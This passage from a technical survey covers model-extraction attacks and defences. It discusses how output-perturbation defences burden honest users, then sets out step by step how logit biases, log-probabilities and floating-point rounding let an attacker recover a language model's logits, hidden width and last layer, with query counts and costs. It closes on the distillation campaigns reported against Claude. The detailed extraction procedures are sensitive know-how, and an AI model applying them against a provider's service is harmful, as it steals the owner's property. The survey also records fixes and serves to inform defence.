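An attacker can also train a network to turn false vectors back into true ones. Lee and colleagues tried this against the reverse sigmoid with 16,670 pairs of true and false vectors. The network recovered some of the lost information, but a copy trained on its output agreed with the target on only 22 per cent of images.

A later and more elaborate attack, *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023), uses the distribution of the answers to infer which defence the owner is using, then restores the clean vectors with a generative model. Training that model requires clean vectors, which an attacker normally can't get from the target. *QUEEN* (2024) describes how shadow models can supply them instead. Because the attacker owns the shadow models, they can apply a known defence to them and see every answer both with and without it.

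Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) conclude in *ModelGuard* that existing ways of perturbing predictions can't effectively stop the latest adaptive attacks. They designed a defence against such attacks and report that it protects better than earlier methods, with less loss of utility.

Ullah and Khojasteh argue that ADS-C is harder to undo because its distortion depends on a hidden proxy and changes with every input. But the defence works only because the proxy resembles the attacker's copy, which the owner has never seen. An attacker who trains a similar proxy might be able to predict some of the distortion. Ullah and Khojasteh leave analysing such attacks to future work.

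### Costs to honest users

ADS-C does not affect applications that use only the label, but it may cause serious mistakes in those that use the scores. In the photograph example, the score for cat falls from 0.721 to 0.400, so a program that refers cases below 0.5 to a person would refer this one unnecessarily. The score for ship rises from 0.013 to 0.381, so a program that estimates the risk of a rare outcome could overstate it nearly thirtyfold. Ullah and Khojasteh reply that honest users of a classifier read the label, but in that case the owner could return only labels, which would give attackers no more information and would not mislead users.

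Adaptive misinformation gives less reliable answers to honest users with unusual or ambiguous inputs, who may need a reliable answer most. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that accuracy for honest users fell by less than 0.5 per cent, but this is an average over ordinary test images and can hide the effect on rare cases.

Caliber degrades service for honest users whose accounts the detector has wrongly flagged. At the 75 per cent setting, they keep about three quarters of the model's accuracy, and normal service returns once the owner removes the flag. Even mild settings that change few labels affect users who need the scores. Wang and colleagues consider Caliber gentler than a ban and argue that it lets owners flag accounts more readily. However, a customer who receives plausible false scores may not know that anything is wrong, as a banned customer would. The researchers recommend an appeal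 process for affected users, regular checks for unfair flagging, and no added noise in safety-critical uses.

How many users this would affect depends on the detector. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, tested a detector for language-model queries on 8,242 honest questions. It wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of them at a low threshold, 1.3 per cent at a higher one and none at the threshold they chose. If a detector flagged 4.2 per cent of honest accounts, Caliber's strongest tested setting would lower the average accuracy for honest users by 0.7 points, but each wrongly flagged user would lose 16.8 points.

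A detector that spares honest users can also miss attackers. Dai and Dong's own defence, which steers flagged attackers towards useless knowledge, reduced a copy's agreement with the target by 8.2 points, but by only 1.1 points when the attacker split the same number of queries across 20 sessions.

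## What language-model interfaces still reveal

A language model writes text by solving a series of classification problems. At each step, the input is the text so far, and the classes are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary. The model computes one logit per token, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the service uses the probabilities to pick the next token. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 100,000 classes at each step.

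Under greedy decoding, the service always picks the most probable token, so the decision boundary consists of the texts after which two tokens tie for the highest logit. An attacker can't approach such a tie in small steps, as they could with an image, because text changes only in whole tokens. But some services let callers set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to a token's logit before softmax. Developers use biases to block unwanted words or steer what the model writes. An attacker can use them to create a tie without changing the text.

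### Measuring a gap with a bias

Suppose a model with only three tokens has read "The cat sat on the" and gives logits of 4 to "mat", 3 to "sofa" and 0 to "roof". With a bias of 3.9 on "roof", the service still returns "mat". With a bias of 4.1, it returns "roof". The smallest bias that makes token $j$ overtake the winner $i$ is the logit gap between them:

$$b_j = z_i - z_j.$$

In an image classifier, the attacker also had to estimate how fast the gap changes with the input. Here each unit of bias shrinks the gap by exactly 1, so the attacker can find the gap by bisection, using only the returned tokens. If biases can go up to 100, about 17 queries measure the gap to within 0.001.

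Many interfaces report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. If the service returns the winning token's log-probability, the attacker can subtract the measured gap to get that of any other token. For "roof", the log-probability is $-0.327 - 4 = -4.327$, which is a probability of 0.013. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They note that OpenAI's interface at the time provided everything the procedure needs, and they used log-probabilities to recover hidden prompts.

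If the service returns log-probabilities for the top five tokens, the attacker doesn't need to search. They add a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the original winner. The difference between two log-probabilities is again a logit gap, so the original gap is

$$z_i - z_j = \log p'_i - \log p'_j + B,$$

where $p'$ is a probability after the bias. With a bias of 10 on "roof", for example, the log-probabilities of "mat" and "roof" are −6.003 and −0.003, which gives $-6 + 10 = 4$. Each query reveals four gaps, so 25,000 queries are enough for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

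Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, also considered a much stricter interface that returns only the winner's log-probability and allows only biases of 0 or −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 shrinks the softmax denominator and makes the winner slightly more probable. If the winner's probability rises from $p$ to $p'$, the other token's original probability is

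$$\frac{1 - p/p'}{1 - 1/e}.$$

Lowering the logit of "sofa" by 1 raises the probability of "mat" from 0.721 to 0.867, so "sofa" must have had a probability of about 0.27. The method is less precise for very rare tokens, because lowering their logits barely changes the top token's probability. Carlini and colleagues compared the methods by the number of queries per logit and the number of correct binary digits in the result.

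| What the service returns | Method | Queries per logit | Correct binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Large bias on four tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability | Bias of −1 on one token | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Token only | Bisection, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Token only | Biases on many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

If an interface withholds log-probabilities, the best attack needs about 15 times as many queries, but the attacker can still measure the gaps between logits precisely. Removing users' ability to set logit biases would hinder the attacker more.

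### Finding the model's width

In a typical language model, nearly all the computation serves to turn the text into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state $s(x)$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per token:

$$z(x) = W\,s(x).$$

The model's hidden width, $h$, is usually a few thousand, much smaller than the vocabulary, which restricts the logits the model can produce. Suppose the toy model had a width of 1 and its last layer were the single column (2, 1, −1). A hidden state of 1 would give the logits (2, 1, −1), and a hidden state of −3 would give (−6, −3, 3). Every output would be a multiple of the same column, so an attacker who compared two outputs could conclude that the width is 1.

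If a model's width is $h$, the first $h$ logit vectors are normally independent, and every later one is a weighted sum of them. The attacker collects logit vectors for many random prompts, makes them the columns of a table, and counts the independent columns. Rounding errors make the columns look slightly more independent than they are, so the attacker computes the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they suddenly drop almost to zero. The table must cover more than $h$ tokens, but not the whole vocabulary.

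Carlini and colleagues tested this on six models whose widths were already public. For five of them, the attack recovered the width exactly or was off by one. For GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, it returned 757, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its commercial models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

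| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 dollar | 4 dollars |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 dollars | 12 dollars |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 dollars | 12 dollars (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 dollars | 2,000 dollars (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 dollars | 8,000 dollars (estimate) |

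OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), published the same month, gave an estimate of the width of a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues had found the same weakness independently. OpenAI's service sometimes gave different answers to the same query, apparently because it was running several slightly different copies of the model. Finlayson and colleagues left the top two tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between them to identify which copy had answered.

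From nearly 6,000 GPT-3.5 Turbo outputs, Finlayson and colleagues found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They concluded that the model's width was probably 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the excess. That reasoning is plausible but weak, because some models have widths that aren't powers of two. The width of babbage-002 is 1,536, and some of Meta's LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo has around 7 billion active parameters, which depends on the width being 4,096 and on the model having ordinary proportions.

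### What the last layer gives an attacker

The same table of logits also reveals the last layer, though only up to a linear transformation. If $G$ is any invertible $h \times h$ matrix, then

$$(WG)\,(G^{-1}s) = W s,$$

so a model with the last layer $WG$ and correspondingly transformed hidden states gives exactly the same outputs. An attacker who sees only outputs can recover $WG$ but can't tell which $G$ they have. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of ada and babbage. After they aligned the result with the true weights, the typical error was at most 0.0007, while the error of a random matrix in their tests on public models was about 0.02.

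If GPT-3.5 Turbo has a width of 4,096, its last layer contains about 410 million weights. That is a small part of the model, and without the earlier layers an attacker can't compute the hidden state for a new text. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to the next layer, because it works only on a linear step, and they consider the immediate practical consequences small. The result is important because it was the first precise extraction of any weights from a deployed language model of this kind.

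An attacker who knows the space of possible outputs also needs fewer queries to recover each later output. Once the attacker has $h$ independent outputs, the gaps for about $h$ tokens determine the gaps for all the others. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a full set of probabilities would then take 800 queries instead of 20,000. This reduction would help an attacker who wants soft labels for training a copy.

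Customers can use the same information to check on a provider. Each model has its own space of possible outputs, so a change in that space shows that the provider has changed the last layer. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the space doesn't, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only other parts of the model. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on successive training snapshots of a small public model and could tell which snapshot had produced an output. They argue that such uses outweigh the harm and that providers don't need to stop revealing this information.

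### The providers' changes in 2024

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies about their attack in December 2023. According to their blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which has the same title as their paper, Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day waiting period and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited callers' ability to use logit biases and log-probabilities in the same query, which made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. Anthropic was not vulnerable because it did not offer logit biases.

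Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the full space of outputs of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $512 with log-probabilities and about $16,400 without them. The second figure assumes eight queries per token, but bisecting a range of 100 to their assumed precision of one millionth takes 27, which would raise the cost to about $55,000. The faster method of Carlini and colleagues uses 3.7 queries per logit, which would lower the cost to about $7,600 but give somewhat less precision. A company that trains its own language models could afford any of these sums.

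Owners can also alter the model to hide its width. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding extra dimensions to the last layer and filling them with faint random noise, so that the model looks wider than it is. In a test, they made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. The gaps between token scores remain almost unchanged.

### What OpenAI returns in late 2026

OpenAI's newest models return less information than earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", so that it answers without first working through the problem. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they never return log-probabilities. The same rule removes the caller's control over temperature, which Carlini and colleagues had identified as another possible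 way to learn about logits. The guide doesn't give a reason for the rule or mention biases.

Where log-probabilities are available, OpenAI's service can return one for each token it writes and for each of the most probable alternatives, according to the interface's technical reference, *Create a model response*. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested the previous generation found the feature unreliable. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed when asked for more than one. A later test of GPT-5.4 succeeded with 20.

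An interface that lists the log probabilities of 20 tokens at each step reveals 19 exact gaps between their logits. If users can't set logit biases, an attacker can't bring other tokens onto the list, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full set of probabilities from such an interface.

Even 20 log-probabilities can reveal the numerical format of a model's logits. Each log-probability equals the token's logit minus a term that all tokens share. In Zhang, Rando and colleagues' *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, the attacker adds back different values for that term until a particular format can store all the resulting logits exactly. One query is enough to identify the format. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16.

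Common programs for running public models, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, also still accept biases. In October 2026, so did the documented interface of OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models.

### A leak through rounding

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities or, in exact arithmetic, the answers to queries with logit biases. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed in October that floating-point arithmetic can reveal this common shift, even when the service returns only a token.

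Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. In the usual 32-bit format, the spacing is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and 0.0000038 just above it. Chen and Gong compare two models, one that gives two tokens the logits 30 and 28, and another that gives them 29.875 and 27.875. The logits differ by 2 in both models, so the models give identical probabilities. The attacker adds a bias of 2 to the first token's logit and $4 + 3 \times 2^{-21}$, or about 4.0000014, to the second's.

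| | Logits (30, 28) | Logits (29.875, 27.875) |
|---|---|---|
| First token with its bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token with its bias, exact | 32.0000014 | 31.8750014 |
| Spacing between stored numbers | 0.0000038 | 0.0000019 |
| Second token with its bias, as stored | 32 | 31.8750019 |
| Result | tie | second token wins |

In exact arithmetic, the second token would win both times, but in the first case the excess is less than half the spacing and disappears in rounding. If the service resolves ties in favour of the first token, it returns different tokens in the two cases, so one query is enough to distinguish the models.

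The attacker repeats such comparisons to find the logits themselves. Two queries identify the two most probable tokens, and up to 23 more bisect the gap between them. Three queries show which token wins a tie. Near a power of two, the rounded comparisons follow a repeating pattern of four steps, so up to three queries find the position in the pattern and up to 21 bisect the values that remain. The attack takes at most 52 queries in total. Chen and Gong also proved that any method that always succeeds needs at least 46 queries after choosing the pair, so their method is close to optimal. If the attacker knows that the logits are in BF16 format, which Zhang and colleagues' method can reveal, at most 15 queries are enough after the first two.

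The limit of 52 depends on several assumptions. The service must use greedy decoding, add each bias in a single 32-bit operation, resolve ties the same way every time, and compute exactly the same logits whenever the attacker repeats a prompt. The attacker must also know roughly how large the logits are, and the permitted biases must be large enough to push the logits past a power of two. On 704 prompts to 11 public models, the method succeeded in all 504 cases where the logits lay in the assumed range. A version that searches several ranges and tries other tokens succeeded in 632 of the 704 cases with biases of up to 100, and in all of them with larger biases.

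Chen and Gong tested complete attacks on their own servers running vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. They recovered the logits exactly for all 128 prompts on each system. This took about 119 queries on average because the attacker had to search for the right range. They did not test a commercial service, where the assumption of identical logits may fail. When they had a model process four inputs at once instead of one, 15 of 16 recovered pairs of logits changed slightly. A busy service may keep changing how many inputs it processes at once.

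An attacker needs the common shift to recover the whole last layer, because the gaps alone leave unknown one component that all the layer's rows share. The shift doesn't help to measure gaps or distances. Chen and Gong recovered the whole last layer of a tiny model with 512 tokens and a width of 64, again up to a linear transformation, with an error of a few parts in a million. This took about 14,300 token choices per prompt, of which only about 2 per cent were used to find the common shift and the rest to find the gaps.

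The fix is to subtract the highest logit from all the logits before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example then become (0, −2), so no later step can distinguish them. Many programs already make this subtraction when they compute softmax, but doing it after adding the biases doesn't hide the shift. In Chen and Gong's tests, the earlier subtraction removed all 2,578 differences that had revealed the shift and changed none of 9,216 choices made with random biases. The gaps between logits remain as easy to measure as before.

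### Copying language models from their text

The largest known campaigns to copy language models relied on the text the models generated. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
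| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced worked examples for training. It also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't mention token probabilities in its account.

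In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations. They accuse the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of this data. Their summary describes the extraction of written reasoning and doesn't mention probabilities either.

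Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation originally meant training a model to match another model's probabilities, but now usually means training on text that a stronger model has written. Each token of that text is a hard label.

Withholding log-probabilities makes each answer less informative, but attackers can still train a copy on the text. If the service picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, the training gradients from many sampled tokens average out to the gradient from soft labels, so sampled text is a noisy substitute for the probabilities. After sampling the next word in the example 1,000 times, an attacker would know the probability of "sofa" to within about 0.014. Companies that collect billions of tokens don't need to repeat prompts, because the copy can combine what it learns from similar texts.

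The two kinds of attack also yield very different information. Finding a single number, the width of a GPT-3.5 model, took up to 40 million queries, more than twice the number of exchanges Anthropic counted. The exchanges with Claude were longer and provided worked examples of the skills the companies wanted.

Defenses against these campaigns therefore focus on who is asking and what they ask for. Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious query patterns, shares information with other companies and the authorities, and checks some kinds of accounts more strictly. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The US agencies recommend detection, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers would give wrongly suspected customers worse results,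 the same drawback as adding noise to a classifier's probabilities.

It is uncertain how much the campaigns improved the companies' models. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, but counts of exchanges and tokens measure only how much text the companies collected. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before imposing new restrictions on AI models.
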